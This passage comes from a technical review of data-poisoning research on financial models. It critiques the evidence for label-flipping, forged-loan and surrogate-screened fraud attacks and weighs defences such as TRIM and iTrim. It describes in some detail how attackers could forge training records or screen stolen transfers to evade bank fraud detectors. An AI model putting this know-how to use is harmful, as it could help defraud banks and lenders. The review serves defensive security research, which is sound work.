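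In this example $a$ is 0.377 and $b$ is 0.005, so a true AUC of 0.95 would be measured as 0.78. With a base rate of 5.5% instead of 8%, flipped test labels alone would lower measured recall to 0.47 and measured AUC to about 0.73. Kure and colleagues reported almost exactly these figures.

Accuracy and precision fell much further than this can explain. The fourth column of the next table shows how an undamaged model would score against flipped test labels if the base rate were 8%. The last column also assumes that training on wrong labels reversed a random 5% of the model's predictions.

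| Measure | Reported, clean | Reported, poisoned | Undamaged model, flipped test labels | 5% of predictions reversed, flipped test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| F1, frauds | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Flipped test labels could therefore account for most of the fall in recall and AUC, but even a damaged model should have matched about 88% of those labels. Kure and colleagues don't state whether they restored the true test labels before scoring. If they did, the fall in recall is also unexplained.

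This weakens Zeng and colleagues' argument that random flips can cause severe failures in finance. They support it with the fall in recall from 88% to 47%, the figure that flipped test labels could most easily have produced.

### Random flips in other experiments

Kure and colleagues also poisoned CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They swapped 500 images between the cat and dog classes, flipped 5% of the labels, and trained a ResNet-50, a deep neural network. Its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 65.1%. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of the test images, so misclassifying all of them would have lowered accuracy by at most 20 points. Accuracy fell by 27 points, so the network must also have got much worse at recognising the other eight classes. When Lu and colleagues flipped labels at a contamination rate of 3% on the same collection, a smaller network of the same family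 lost only 0.16 points.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a cleaner test of random flips. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, with 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. They replaced the labels of randomly chosen training images with random wrong ones and left the test set alone. These are the percentage points of accuracy that each model lost:

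| Model | Digits, 5% flipped | Digits, 20% flipped | Clothing, 5% flipped | Clothing, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.40 | 7.05 | 1.90 | 5.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | 2.75 | 4.95 | 5.15 | 6.00 |
| Random forest | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The random forest lost less than a point at the contamination rate where the fraud detector supposedly lost 23 points. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, and a loss of 0.55 points is only 11 test images, so the small differences between the random forest's results mean little. Wrong labels were also less harmful in their task than in fraud detection, because the classes were the same size and the wrong labels were spread over nine alternatives, so no single wrong label became common.

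The linear models lost more, which shows how much the theory depends on ample data and a flexible model. Each image has 784 pixels, so a linear model must estimate hundreds of weights for each class from only 8,000 images, and it can fit some of the wrong labels by chance.

Random forests are not always this robust. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) sorted 8,054 malware samples into seven families and flipped from 10% to 100% of the labels in each family. The random forest's accuracy fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of the labels were flipped, as it would if the model copied the wrong labels. A support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% were flipped. This is plausible because, if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other six families, the right label remains the most common one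 until about 86% are wrong.

Bhargava and Stamp contradict themselves about which labels they flipped, referring in one place to the test set and in another to the training data. Flipped test labels would have lowered every model's score from the start, so the support vector machine's steady accuracy suggests they flipped only training labels. If so, the random forest really was fragile on this dataset. But even a forest that reproduced every wrong label would lose only about five percentage points of accuracy at a contamination rate of 5%.

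Apart from the fraud experiment, all of these measurements come from images or malware. The image and malware results make the fraud figures look doubtful, but they don't show how much label flipping would hurt a real fraud detector's performance. To measure that, researchers would need to flip labels only in the training claims, test on claims with trusted labels, and publish the base rate of fraud with the results.

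### Random flips against chosen flips

Lu and colleagues compared label flipping with an optimised attack that altered the images and left the labels correct. The optimised attack did more damage, but its advantage may have come partly from being able to change the features. A fairer comparison would limit both attackers to flipping the same number of labels.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, made that comparison. Their method works out how each possible flip would affect the next training step. In logistic regression with two classes, a record with features $x$, label $y$ (0 or 1) and predicted probability $p$ contributes

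$$(p-y)\,x$$

to the gradient. Changing the label from 0 to 1 therefore subtracts $x$, and changing it from 1 to 0 adds $x$. The attacker calculates which flips would do most to turn the gradient away from its honest direction and makes as many of them as its budget allows. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for a single training step, though not necessarily for the whole training run.

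El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5% to 45% of labels flipped and averaged the results over six runs. Chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips, both for logistic regression and for a small neural network. However, their attacker reads the model's parameters in every round of training and chooses its flips again each time. A broker that delivers its loans once and never sees the model gets no such feedback. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that such an attacker could train a surrogate model on its own records and use it to choose flips.

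An attacker also needs spare records to choose from. For the same total number of flips, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that having access to more records often did more damage than flipping a larger share of a small set. An attacker that controls half the records and flips a tenth of them can pick the most harmful flips, up to 5% of the dataset. One that controls only 5% and flips them all has no choice to make, so if there are only two classes, it does the same damage as a random attacker with the same records. Feedback would therefore be of little use to the broker if it was already willing to flip all 300 of its labels. The broker could only use it to leave out flips that would help the lender.

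Attackers can sometimes choose which labels to flip without feedback. Some rank records by the trading profit they would produce, and others target one class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attack on a vehicle classifier changed 48 labels, or 0.5% of the training set, from "truck" to "car". The trained model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the training data, so 48 random flips would have hit only one or two of them.

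This result is surprisingly strong. The attacker relabelled only about one truck in six, and by the formula for unequal flip rates, a model with ample data should still have recognised trucks. Losing nearly all the trucks should also have lowered overall accuracy by almost three points if the clean model had recognised them. That model may have recognised few trucks to begin with. The general warning still holds, because errors in a rare class can't reduce accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. An insurer with a fraud rate of 2% could miss every fraud and still report 98% accuracy, so it should track recall on claims with trusted labels.

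Some training methods limit the damage from both random and chosen flips. Mazuelas and Álvarez designed a boosting method that keeps every margin between −½ and ½, so a single wrong label can't dominate training as it can in AdaBoost. They prove that the method's extra error, compared with training on unlimited clean data, is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \left(\varepsilon_{\text{est}} + 2P_{\text{noise}} + \lambda\right)\lVert \mu - \mu_0 \rVert_1$$

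Here $P_{\text{noise}}$ is the share of wrong labels, and the final factor measures how far the trained model's weights are from the ideal model's. The other terms cover incomplete optimisation, sampling error and a setting that is normally $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a lender with 10,000 loans, that setting is 0.01, while 5% wrong labels contribute 0.10. The 0.10 depends only on how many labels are wrong, but the final factor can depend on which labels the attacker flips, because the model learns its weights from the poisoned data. The bound may therefore differ between random and chosen flips.

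## Using public data in place of feedback against loan and stock models

A broker that never sees the lender's model can't measure how much harm each forged loan does. But it may be able to collect data similar to the lender's, use them to estimate what the model has learned, and design its forgeries accordingly. Researchers have tested two versions of this on financial data. In the first, the attacker forges loans using little more than averages and correlations. In the second, the attacker simulates trades on past share prices and uses the profits to choose which training labels to flip.

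### Forging loans to distort interest rates

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attacked linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. One of their three datasets was a public set of 887,383 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Each loan has 89 features once categories such as its purpose are converted to yes-or-no columns. The models predicted each loan's interest rate, not whether the borrower would default, so a successful attack would make a lender misprice its loans.

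They scaled every feature and interest rate to between 0 and 1 and measured damage by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the predicted and true rates on loans kept out of training. If real rates ran from 5% to 30%, an MSE of 0.03 would mean a typical error of about 4.3 percentage points.

Their optimised attack solves the same two-level problem as the attack by Lu and colleagues on image classifiers, but linear regression makes the problem much easier. Training ends at the point where the gradient of the loss is zero. If the attacker changes a forged loan slightly, that point moves. Because the gradient must also be zero at the new point, the attacker can calculate how far it moves by solving a set of linear equations.

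The attack starts with copies of randomly chosen genuine loans and moves each one's interest rate to the far end of the scale. It then uses the gradient to improve the forged loans one at a time. Earlier attacks on classifiers adjusted only the features, since a label such as "repaid" can only stay the same or flip. An interest rate can take any value, so Jagielski and colleagues adjusted that too. These are the errors they reported for LASSO, the form of regression that sets most weights to zero, on the loan data:

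| Attack | MSE at 12% contamination | MSE at 16% | MSE at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier gradient method, adjusting features only | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Best version, adjusting features and interest rates | 0.030 | 0.0338 | 0.0376 |

Adding more forgeries barely increased the damage from the earlier method but steadily increased the damage from the new one. Both had less effect on loans than on house prices, where the best attack pushed LASSO's error to 0.369. Interest rates didn't follow a straight line well, so the models' errors were already high and the attack had less accuracy to destroy.

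### An attack built from averages and correlations

The second attack, StatP, doesn't use gradients or the individual training records. The attacker estimates the average of each feature and how the features vary together (their covariances). The attacker then draws artificial loans from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and covariances, and rounds every feature to 0 or 1. Finally, the attacker gets the model's predicted rate for each artificial loan and records the opposite extreme, so a loan with a high predicted rate gets the lowest rate on the scale.

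The arithmetic of least squares explains why extreme records work. With a single feature, adding one forged record $(x, y)$ to $n$ genuine ones changes the slope of the fitted line by approximately

$$\Delta w \approx \frac{(x - \bar x)\,\bigl(y - f(x)\bigr)}{n\,\sigma_x^2}$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\sigma_x^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, and $f(x)$ is the model's prediction. The change is largest when the feature is far from its average and the rate is far from the prediction. Suppose the average loan size is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forged loan of size 1 is 0.6 above the average, and one of size 0.5 is 0.1 above it. If their rates are equally far from the prediction, the larger loan changes the slope six times as much.

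As published, the attack does require querying the model to find out which extreme is the wrong one. This is a limited form of outcome feedback. The queries come before the poisoning, so they can't show whether the poisoning worked, and each one shows only whether the predicted rate is in the upper or lower half of the scale.

An attacker could estimate the lender's model without the lender's help. With one feature, the slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the feature and the interest rate, divided by the feature's variance. Similarly, in all four methods that Jagielski and colleagues tested (ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO and elastic net), the training data affect the finished weights only through averages and covariances. An attacker with good estimates of these, including those involving the interest rate, can compute a close copy of the model if it can also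 guess how heavily the lender penalises large weights. A public sample of similar loans supplies nearly everything the attacker needs, so hiding the individual loans achieves very little.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested poison that they designed using a substitute set of records and then added to the target's training data. In this setting, the attacker doesn't know the trained weights and estimates them from the substitute data. On the loan data, the resulting error was between 1% lower and 11% higher than with poison designed using the target's own records, depending on the attack and the type of regression.

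The results on house prices were less stable. When the attacker used substitute data, the optimised attack lost more than half its effect against ridge regression but became 78% more damaging against LASSO. The dataset had 275 features for only 1,460 houses, so the estimates may have varied a lot between samples.

The attacker in these tests still knows which features the lender uses and how it trains its model. Jagielski and colleagues called this setting black-box. In a follow-up, *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), Wen, Zhao and colleagues, who again included Oprea, said the setting was mislabelled and preferred "grey-box".

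### How the two attacks compared

The optimised attack generally did more damage than StatP across the three datasets, but not on the loans. There, LASSO's error was 11% higher under StatP than under the optimised attack, and ridge regression's error was about the same under both. Jagielski and colleagues plotted the errors under StatP at each contamination rate instead of tabulating them. If the 11% applies at 20% contamination, LASSO's error there was about 0.042 under StatP, compared with 0.0376 under the optimised attack.

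StatP was also much faster. The optimised attack on LASSO took an average of 160 seconds on the loan data, while StatP produced the same number of forgeries in about 0.01 seconds.

StatP can do more harm than the optimised attack despite using less information, because the optimised attack moves from its starting point towards the nearest peak in the model's error and may miss a higher one elsewhere. StatP goes straight to the extremes, where each record has the most influence. Its success shows that the optimised attack wasn't making full use of its information, so the comparison doesn't establish that the extra information was useless.

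The absolute figures also depend on the set-up. When Wen and colleagues reran the optimised attack on the same loan dataset at 20% contamination, they reported an error of 0.062 for LASSO, about 65% higher than the original figure. They reported 0.094 for their own attack, but that attack aims to increase the error over all the training records, including the forged ones, so a higher figure may not mean that the model prices genuine loans any worse.

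### Implausible loans and more flexible models

Jagielski and colleagues say that methods for removing outliers fail against their forgeries because the forgeries resemble genuine data, but that resemblance is doubtful for StatP. Its artificial loans start with realistic averages and covariances, but rounding then moves every feature to an extreme. The borrower's state of residence takes up many yes-or-no columns, most with averages close to zero. Few of the values drawn for those columns would round up to 1, so many forged loans would have no state, and a few might have two. The published description has no step to prevent this. A lender could reject such loans by checking that each borrower lives in exactly one state.

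*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) also found that StatP worked on linear models but had little effect on more flexible ones. With 10% contamination, a neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. The forged records have extreme values for every feature, which genuine records rarely do, so a flexible model can fit the forgeries and still predict correctly elsewhere. A linear model has to compromise between the forged and genuine records. The network's error was already high before the attack, so its small rise is weak evidence, but two other flexible methods behaved similarly.

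Müller and colleagues therefore designed an attack, called Flip, that needs no queries and no knowledge of the victim's model. The attacker takes a smaller set of genuine records from the same field, picks those whose outcomes are nearest to either end of the plausible range, and moves each outcome to the opposite end without changing the features. In the loan data, a loan with one of the lowest interest rates would be given the highest. Because the features are real, the forged records directly contradict genuine ones, and even a flexible model can't fit both.

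The tests of Flip covered 26 datasets, including the Lending Club loans, and seven kinds of regression. At 4% contamination, the average error of most models doubled. In a dataset used to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin, 2% contamination raised the median error across the seven models by about 30%. The 59 contributors to that dataset supplied 1.7% each on average, so a single contributor with an ordinary share could do noticeable harm without any feedback.

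Huber regression is a defence against Flip. It counts large errors less heavily than ordinary regression does, and its error on the warfarin data rose by less than 1%. But it did badly against the optimised attack. In one of the tests by Jagielski and colleagues, on house prices, its error was more than three times that of an undefended ridge model trained on the same poisoned data.

### Training only on the loans that fit

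Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, which trains the model on the records that fit it best. Suppose the lender has 10,000 loans and knows that 300 are forged. TRIM first fits a model to 9,700 loans chosen at random. It then measures the model's error on each of the 10,000, keeps the 9,700 with the smallest errors, and fits a new model to those. It repeats these steps until the loss stops falling. The process must end because neither choosing better-fitting loans nor refitting the model can increase the loss, and there are finitely many ways to choose 9,700 loans.

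TRIM comes with a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the forgeries. Let $\alpha$ be the number of forged records per genuine one, which must be below 1. Let $\theta^*$ be the model that the lender would have trained on the $n$ genuine records $D_{tr}$ alone, and $\hat\theta$ the model with the lowest possible loss on any $n$ records from the poisoned set. Then there is a set $D'$ of $(1-\alpha)n$ genuine records for which

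$$\mathrm{MSE}(D', \hat\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\; L(D_{tr}, \theta^*)$$

TRIM could have kept exactly the genuine records, so its best choice must fit at least as well. At most 300 of the 9,700 records it keeps are forged, so at least 9,400 are genuine. The total squared error of these genuine records can't exceed the total for everything TRIM kept, and dividing their total by 9,400 instead of 9,700 gives the extra factor.

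For the broker's 300 loans, $\alpha$ is 0.031 and the factor is 1.03. At a contamination rate of 20%, there is one forged record for every four genuine ones, so the factor is 1.33. Jagielski and colleagues mention a factor of 1.25, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a contamination rate of about 17%.

The guarantee covers 9,400 of the genuine loans but not the other 300. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on $D'$ should be close to the error on all genuine loans when there are few forgeries. That would be true of a random subset, but TRIM leaves out the loans that fit worst.

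Suppose 300 of the genuine loans went to small businesses, at a range of moderate rates, and the broker forges 300 identical small-business loans at a very high rate. Identical loans are easy to fit perfectly, so the model with the lowest loss may be one fitted to the forgeries instead of the real small-business loans. That model would overcharge every small business, while its error on the other 9,400 genuine loans would satisfy the guarantee. A check for duplicates would catch this crude version of the attack, but a lender should still look at which loans TRIM discards.

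The guarantee also assumes that TRIM finds the best set of records. In practice it can settle on a worse one, because each round starts from the previous model. Wen and colleagues note that TRIM could take an exponential number of rounds in the worst case, though it never needed more than a few dozen in the original experiments.

TRIM performed much better in those experiments than its guarantee requires. Against the optimised attack, its error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, and it ran in about 0.02 seconds. Reject On Negative Impact, a defence Nelson and colleagues designed for spam filters, raised the poisoned ridge model's error by 18%. A single forged record has too little effect on a regression model to stand out the way a dictionary email does.

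### Guessing how many loans are forged

TRIM requires the user to specify how many records to discard, which a lender under attack won't know. Müller and colleagues poisoned 4% of three datasets, including the loan data, and tried TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. The error increased when the guess was too low, because forgeries stayed in the training data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful genuine records.

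Their improved version, iTrim, tries a series of guesses at the number of forged records and records the training error for each. The error falls steeply while there are forgeries left to remove, then levels off, and iTrim picks the first guess where it levels off. On the warfarin data, iTrim reduced the median error from 11.07 to 8.51, close to the clean value of 8.49. Flip creates records with very large errors, which makes the levelling-off easy to spot. It might be harder to spot if an attacker moved each outcome only part of the way, though each record would then do less damage.

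Wen and colleagues suggested another defence, Proda, which draws many small groups of records at random, so that at least one group is almost certain to contain no forgeries. It fits a model to each group, finds the records nearest to that model, refits, and keeps the model with the lowest error. When the contamination rate is unknown, they recommend assuming 20%.

They describe Proda as faster than TRIM, but the number of groups it needs grows very quickly with the number of features. A group must contain at least one more record than there are features, and every record in it must be genuine. For a one in 100,000 chance of failure, their formula gives these numbers:

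| Features | Records per group | Assumed contamination rate | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 29 |
| 89 | 90 | 3% | About 170 |
| 89 | 90 | 20% | About 6 billion |

Wen and colleagues tested Proda on only the first four features of the loan data because they had limited computing power. A lender with all 89 features could use Proda only if it had good reason to assume a low contamination rate.

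### Choosing share-price labels by profit

Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, poisoned a model that trades Google shares. They took daily prices for 2006–2018 from Kaggle, a public data site, then trained the model on 2006–2014 and tested it on the later years. Each record was a window of 30 daily price changes, from which the model predicted whether to buy or sell. The price 14 days later determined the correct answer.

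The model was a one-dimensional convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters along a sequence to detect short patterns, in this case in the price changes, and then combines what it finds into a probability for each decision. The attack on it had four steps:

1. Train a model on the clean records.
2. Simulate trading on every training window and record the profit.
3. Sort the windows by profit and swap the "buy" and "sell" labels on the worst 10%.
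4. Train a new model on the altered records.

The attacker changed 10% of the labels because roughly that share of the windows was disproportionately unprofitable. Nine years of daily prices give about 2,200 windows, so this meant changing about 220 labels.

If the clean model lost money on a window, it had probably bought before a fall or sold before a rise. Swapping that window's label trains the new model to make the same mistake. The attacker could instead have flipped the labels on the most profitable windows, to make the model unlearn its best trades, but Gallagher and colleagues didn't test this.

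In the trading simulation on the test years, the clean model made $2,748 and the poisoned model lost $915, but accuracy fell only slightly. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy counts every wrong decision equally, while profit depends on how far the price moves. The attack also selected windows for their cost. A trading firm that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss an attack like this, so it should also compare each new model's simulated profits with the old model's.

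### What the 130% figure measures

Zeng and colleagues write that flipping 10% of the labels "increases losses by more than 130%". The clean model made an overall profit, so it had no overall loss to increase. The figure probably comes from the $3,663 that flipping the labels took off the final result, which is 133% of the original profit. Loss in the other sense, the quantity that training minimises, rose by 119%, from 2.65 to 5.8.

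Zeng and colleagues also say that the attack caused the maximum financial damage with very few changes, and that the data included futures returns. The experiment used only Google's share price. Gallagher and colleagues reported no results for random flips or any other way of choosing labels, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from ranking the windows by profit. Random flips might have done real harm, because 2,200 windows of noisy prices aren't much data. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, so the worst 10% may come from only a few bad periods for the model.

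Chance could also account for some of the damage. Gallagher and colleagues trained another clean model for a different part of their work, and its loss was 4.95 instead of 2.65. They attribute this difference of 2.30 to the random weights at the start of training. By comparison, poisoning changed the loss by 3.15. They don't report repeated runs of the attack, which would show whether the fall in profit was larger than the usual variation between models.

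The clean model wasn't a good forecaster either. If the reported losses are averages per prediction, as is usual, a model that always gave a 50% chance of "buy" would score 0.69, far better than 2.65. Google's share price also roughly doubled between the start of 2015 and the end of 2017, so a model could have made money in the test years just by buying more often than it sold. Gallagher and colleagues don't compare the $2,748 with the profit from holding the shares. They acknowledge that share prices are very hard to predict accurately, and suggest that label flipping might do more harm to a model that predicted well.

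### A profit signal from public prices

To rank the windows, the attacker needs to know what happened to the price after each one and needs a model whose trades it can simulate. The prices are public. The experiment used a copy of the victim's design trained on the victim's clean data, but an attacker can train its own surrogate on the same public prices. The attacker never has to see the victim's predictions or trading results.

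An attacker could skip the surrogate and rank the windows by how far the price moved in the following 14 days, since a wrong decision loses the most money when the move is large. Nobody has tested whether this would work as well as using the surrogate.

Gallagher and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box and say that an attacker would need access to the network's internals. The label-flip method requires less than that, because none of its steps uses the victim's weights. The attacker would still have to guess the window length, the forecast period and the type of model. The experiment offers only slight evidence that the attack would work after a wrong guess, because the model that ranked the windows and the model that learned from the flipped labels were trained separately but had the same design.

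An attacker who ranks records this way gets no feedback from the victim but still has a signal of how much each record is worth. Zeng and colleagues argue for random flips on the assumption that no such signal is available, but for listed shares anyone can download it.

The attacker in the share-price experiment can download the victim's whole price history, but a lender's repayment outcomes are private. A lender earns the interest on a loan if the borrower repays and loses a large part of the principal if the borrower doesn't. The broker knows how its own 300 loans turned out, so it can rank them by profit, and they are the only loans it can alter. But it lacks the data to train a good surrogate. If 5% of borrowers default, its 300 loans include only about 15 defaults, too few to estimate how dozens of features affect risk.

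Time also favours the share-price attacker, who learns the outcome of each window after 14 days. A loan can take years to default.

Public loan data can partly replace the missing feedback. The Lending Club dataset includes how much principal each borrower has paid off, so an attacker could use it to study which loans lose money. But borrowers on a peer-to-peer platform may differ from a bank's customers in ways that affect default, and the attacker has none of the bank's private outcomes to check whether they do. In the successful transfers that Jagielski and colleagues reported, the substitute records came from the same source as the victim's, which is the easiest case.

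### Who writes the labels

In both experiments, the attacker can write outcomes as well as features, which may be harder than the rest of the attack. A firm that buys market data normally receives prices and computes the "buy" and "sell" labels itself. To change a label, a dishonest data vendor would have to change the later price, which would also alter the price changes in many other windows. The firm could find the error by comparing the price with another vendor's.

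Public prices therefore help the defender more than the attacker. If someone has changed the stored labels, the firm can recalculate all 2,200 from an independent source and find every flip. It doesn't need to know how the attacker chose the flips or how many there are, so it avoids the guesswork that TRIM requires.

Gallagher and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get the access it needs through malicious employees, network breaches or data theft. An employee who can edit the training labels may well be able to see the model and its profits too, which would be better feedback than public prices. Public prices are more useful to an outside supplier of labelled data, such as a company that sells ready-made trading signals. Its customers can protect themselves by checking past signals against actual prices before training on them.

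The interest rates in the Lending Club experiment raise a similar problem. A lender sets and records its own rates, so a broker couldn't easily falsify them. A company that sells data on other lenders' rates would be in a better position to do so. Jagielski and colleagues also list the amount of principal repaid among the features, although no lender knows this when it sets the rate on a new loan. Their results show how forged records can distort a regression model, but a lender couldn't use that model to price loans.

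Default labels are easier for the broker to falsify. If the broker collected the repayments on the 300 loans it supplied, the lender may have no other record of who repaid. The lender could ask for bank statements for a random sample of those loans, or check them against a credit bureau's files. Either would take more work than downloading a list of share prices, and a bureau that gets its data from the same broker would repeat the false labels.

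## Poisoning bank fraud detectors through ordinary transactions

A bank decides which payments to record as fraud, so a fraudster who steals from its accounts can't falsify labels directly, as a broker that collects repayments can with its own loans. But if the bank mistakes a stolen payment for a genuine one, it adds that payment to its training data with the wrong label, which gives the fraudster a chance to corrupt the next model without altering the bank's records.

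### Where the labels come from

A fraud detector scores each payment as it comes in, and the bank blocks the most suspicious ones or passes them to investigators, who record which were fraudulent. Nobody reviews the rest, so the bank treats them as legitimate unless a customer complains. With card payments, a complaint can lead to a chargeback, in which the customer's bank reverses the payment.

These labels arrive at different speeds. An investigator may settle a flagged payment within days, but a customer may not notice a fraudulent one until the next statement, and may never notice a small one. A "legitimate" label on last week's payment means only that nobody has reported it yet. A bank that retrains immediately will include undiscovered frauds labeled as legitimate, while waiting for every complaint means training on old data.

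Undiscovered frauds have the same effect as flipped labels. Investigators see only what the detector flags, so the undiscovered share is highest for the kinds of fraud that the detector already misses. If it misses one kind completely and no customer complains, the bank records every such fraud as a legitimate payment, and retraining reinforces the mistake. The wrong labels would hardly change the bank's decisions if it missed the same small share of every kind of fraud.

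### What a fraudster controls and sees

In *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), a fraudster with a stolen card can choose some features of a payment, such as the amount, and knows but can't change others, such as the card details. The fraudster can't see the remaining features, which are mostly totals and averages that the bank computes from earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal. The paper assumes that the fraudster knows how the bank builds its features but not the weights of the trained model, which change over time.

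The fraudster also learns whether each payment went through. This is outcome feedback, so a card fraudster isn't strictly a no-feedback attacker, but the feedback is limited and risky to get. An attacker can send an image classifier thousands of test images before the real attack, whereas every test of a fraud detector is an attempted fraud, and the fraudster may lose the card if the payment is refused.

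Lunghi and colleagues treat the attack as a trade-off between trying new kinds of payment and repeating one that works. Their attack uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, with a reward of 1 for each accepted payment and 0 for each refusal. The payments don't have to look natural to a person, because investigators see only the few that the system flags.

A fraudster can't tell from an accepted payment whether the poisoning worked, because they don't see whether the bank later corrected the label, when it retrained, or whether the new model is any more lenient. To find out, they have to risk another payment. Lunghi and colleagues designed their attack to get payments accepted, not to change the model, although any accepted payment could end up in the training data.

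Research on attacks that unfold over many retrainings is fairly new. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that researchers developed most attacks against static systems, but many real applications process a continuous stream of data.

### Simulated thefts from an Italian bank

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano simulated this kind of poisoning against six fraud detectors. They used about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank, dated October 2014 to February 2015. About 1% were frauds, most of them artificial because the bank supplied only about 600 real ones.

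The simulated attacker had malware on the devices of 30 customers, so it could read their past transfers and send new ones in their names. It chose amounts and times that fitted each customer's habits. If the detector accepted a transfer, the bank stored it as legitimate and used it at the next retraining, one or two weeks later, and the attacker tried to steal more. If the detector flagged a transfer, the bank froze the account and the attacker could no longer use it. Each attack lasted up to two months.

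Before sending a transfer, the attacker tried it on a surrogate model, which Paladini and colleagues call an oracle. If the oracle rejected it, the attacker lowered the amount and tried again. They gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

- In the black-box setting, it knew nothing about the detector, its features or its retraining schedule.
- In the grey-box setting, it knew the features and the schedule.
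- In the white-box setting, it knew everything, so its oracle was an exact copy of the detector.

The "black-box" attacker knew more than the term implies. It trained its surrogate on about 588,000 labelled transfers from the same bank, recorded in 2012–13, and built its features in the same way as the bank. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that banks don't share such data, and that because both datasets came from one bank, the results don't show how well the attack would work with a surrogate trained on different customers. Lunghi and colleagues consider both of the attacker's main resources hard to get, since infecting a customer's device is much harder than stealing a card and few criminals could obtain a large set of labelled frauds.

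### What the oracle was worth

The detectors caught between 90% and 94% of ordinary frauds in testing. They achieved this by being very suspicious, and roughly four-fifths or more of the transfers they flagged were legitimate. They did much worse against transfers that the attacker had screened. These are the averages of three runs for the attacker who raised amounts fastest, with retraining every two weeks:

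| Detector | Crafted transfers accepted without screening (estimate) | Accepted after screening by the surrogate | Stolen with the surrogate | Stolen with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2% | 49% | €65,107 | €347,093 |
| Active learning (a random forest plus a neural network that looks for anomalies) | 2% | 53% | €62,549 | €279,612 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 5% | 70% | €264,530 | €468,046 |
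| Neural network | 13% | 78% | €273,443 | €488,120 |
| Logistic regression | 17% | 73% | €238,913 | €871,092 |
| Linear support vector machine | 22% | 76% | €349,876 | €1,029,231 |

Paladini and colleagues didn't test an attacker without an oracle, so the second column is estimated from their white-box runs. In those runs the oracle was a copy of the detector, so the bank would have accepted the same share of crafted transfers as the oracle did if the attacker had sent them all. On this estimate, the surrogate raised the acceptance rate from 2% to 49% against the random forest and from 22% to 76% against the support vector machine.

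The estimate probably overstates the oracle's value. When the oracle rejected a transfer, the attacker lowered the amount and submitted it to the oracle again, so the unscreened transfers may include several attempts at the same payment. A cautious attacker without an oracle could have started with small sums.

The bank never detected the attacker who had an exact copy of its detector, and that attacker stole between 1.8 and 5.3 times as much as the attacker with the surrogate. Knowing only the features and the schedule brought no consistent benefit. Against XGBoost, which the attacker also used as its surrogate, the attacker with this extra knowledge stole €190,480, while the attacker without it stole €264,530. There were only three runs of 30 randomly chosen victims, so the choice of victims could explain a difference of this size.

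*AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis from the same university, compared attacks that follow the surrogate's gradient with attacks that use only its output, on five types of detector. The gradient attacks stole far less, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector. Biarese attributes this to their less accurate surrogate. A gradient attack needs a smooth model such as a neural network, so it can't use boosted decision trees, which Paladini and colleagues had found to be the best surrogate. The gradient attacks' transfers were harder to detect but worth less money.

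### Did retraining help the attacker?

The thefts show that the attacker could evade the detectors, but not how much of the stolen money was due to poisoning. In the black-box runs, the bank accepted between about 55 and 113 of the attacker's transfers, at most 0.024% of the 476,000 records in the dataset. The bank also had nearly 5,000 correctly labelled frauds to counter them.

An accepted fraud also helps the attacker even if the model isn't retrained. The detectors compare each transfer with the customer's history, such as the total sent in the past week. Once the bank accepts a fraudulent payment as legitimate, that payment becomes part of the history, and a second payment of the same size looks less unusual.

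Paladini and colleagues would have needed a run in which the bank kept the attacker's transfers in the customer histories but left them out of retraining to separate the two effects. They don't report one, though they found that the stolen sums grew each week, by between 21% and 128% on average in the black-box runs. But the attacker planned to raise its amounts from the start, so this growth can't show that the detectors became more lenient.

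Comparing retraining schedules is a weak test of whether poisoned retraining caused the thefts. If it did, a bank that retrained every week should usually have lost more than one that retrained every two weeks. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall, except that a bank using a neural network lost almost twice as much with weekly retraining when the attacker had an exact copy of the network. Frequent retraining also lets the bank learn from newly detected frauds, which may have offset the effect of poisoning in the other cases.

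### Eight detectors and an implausible theft

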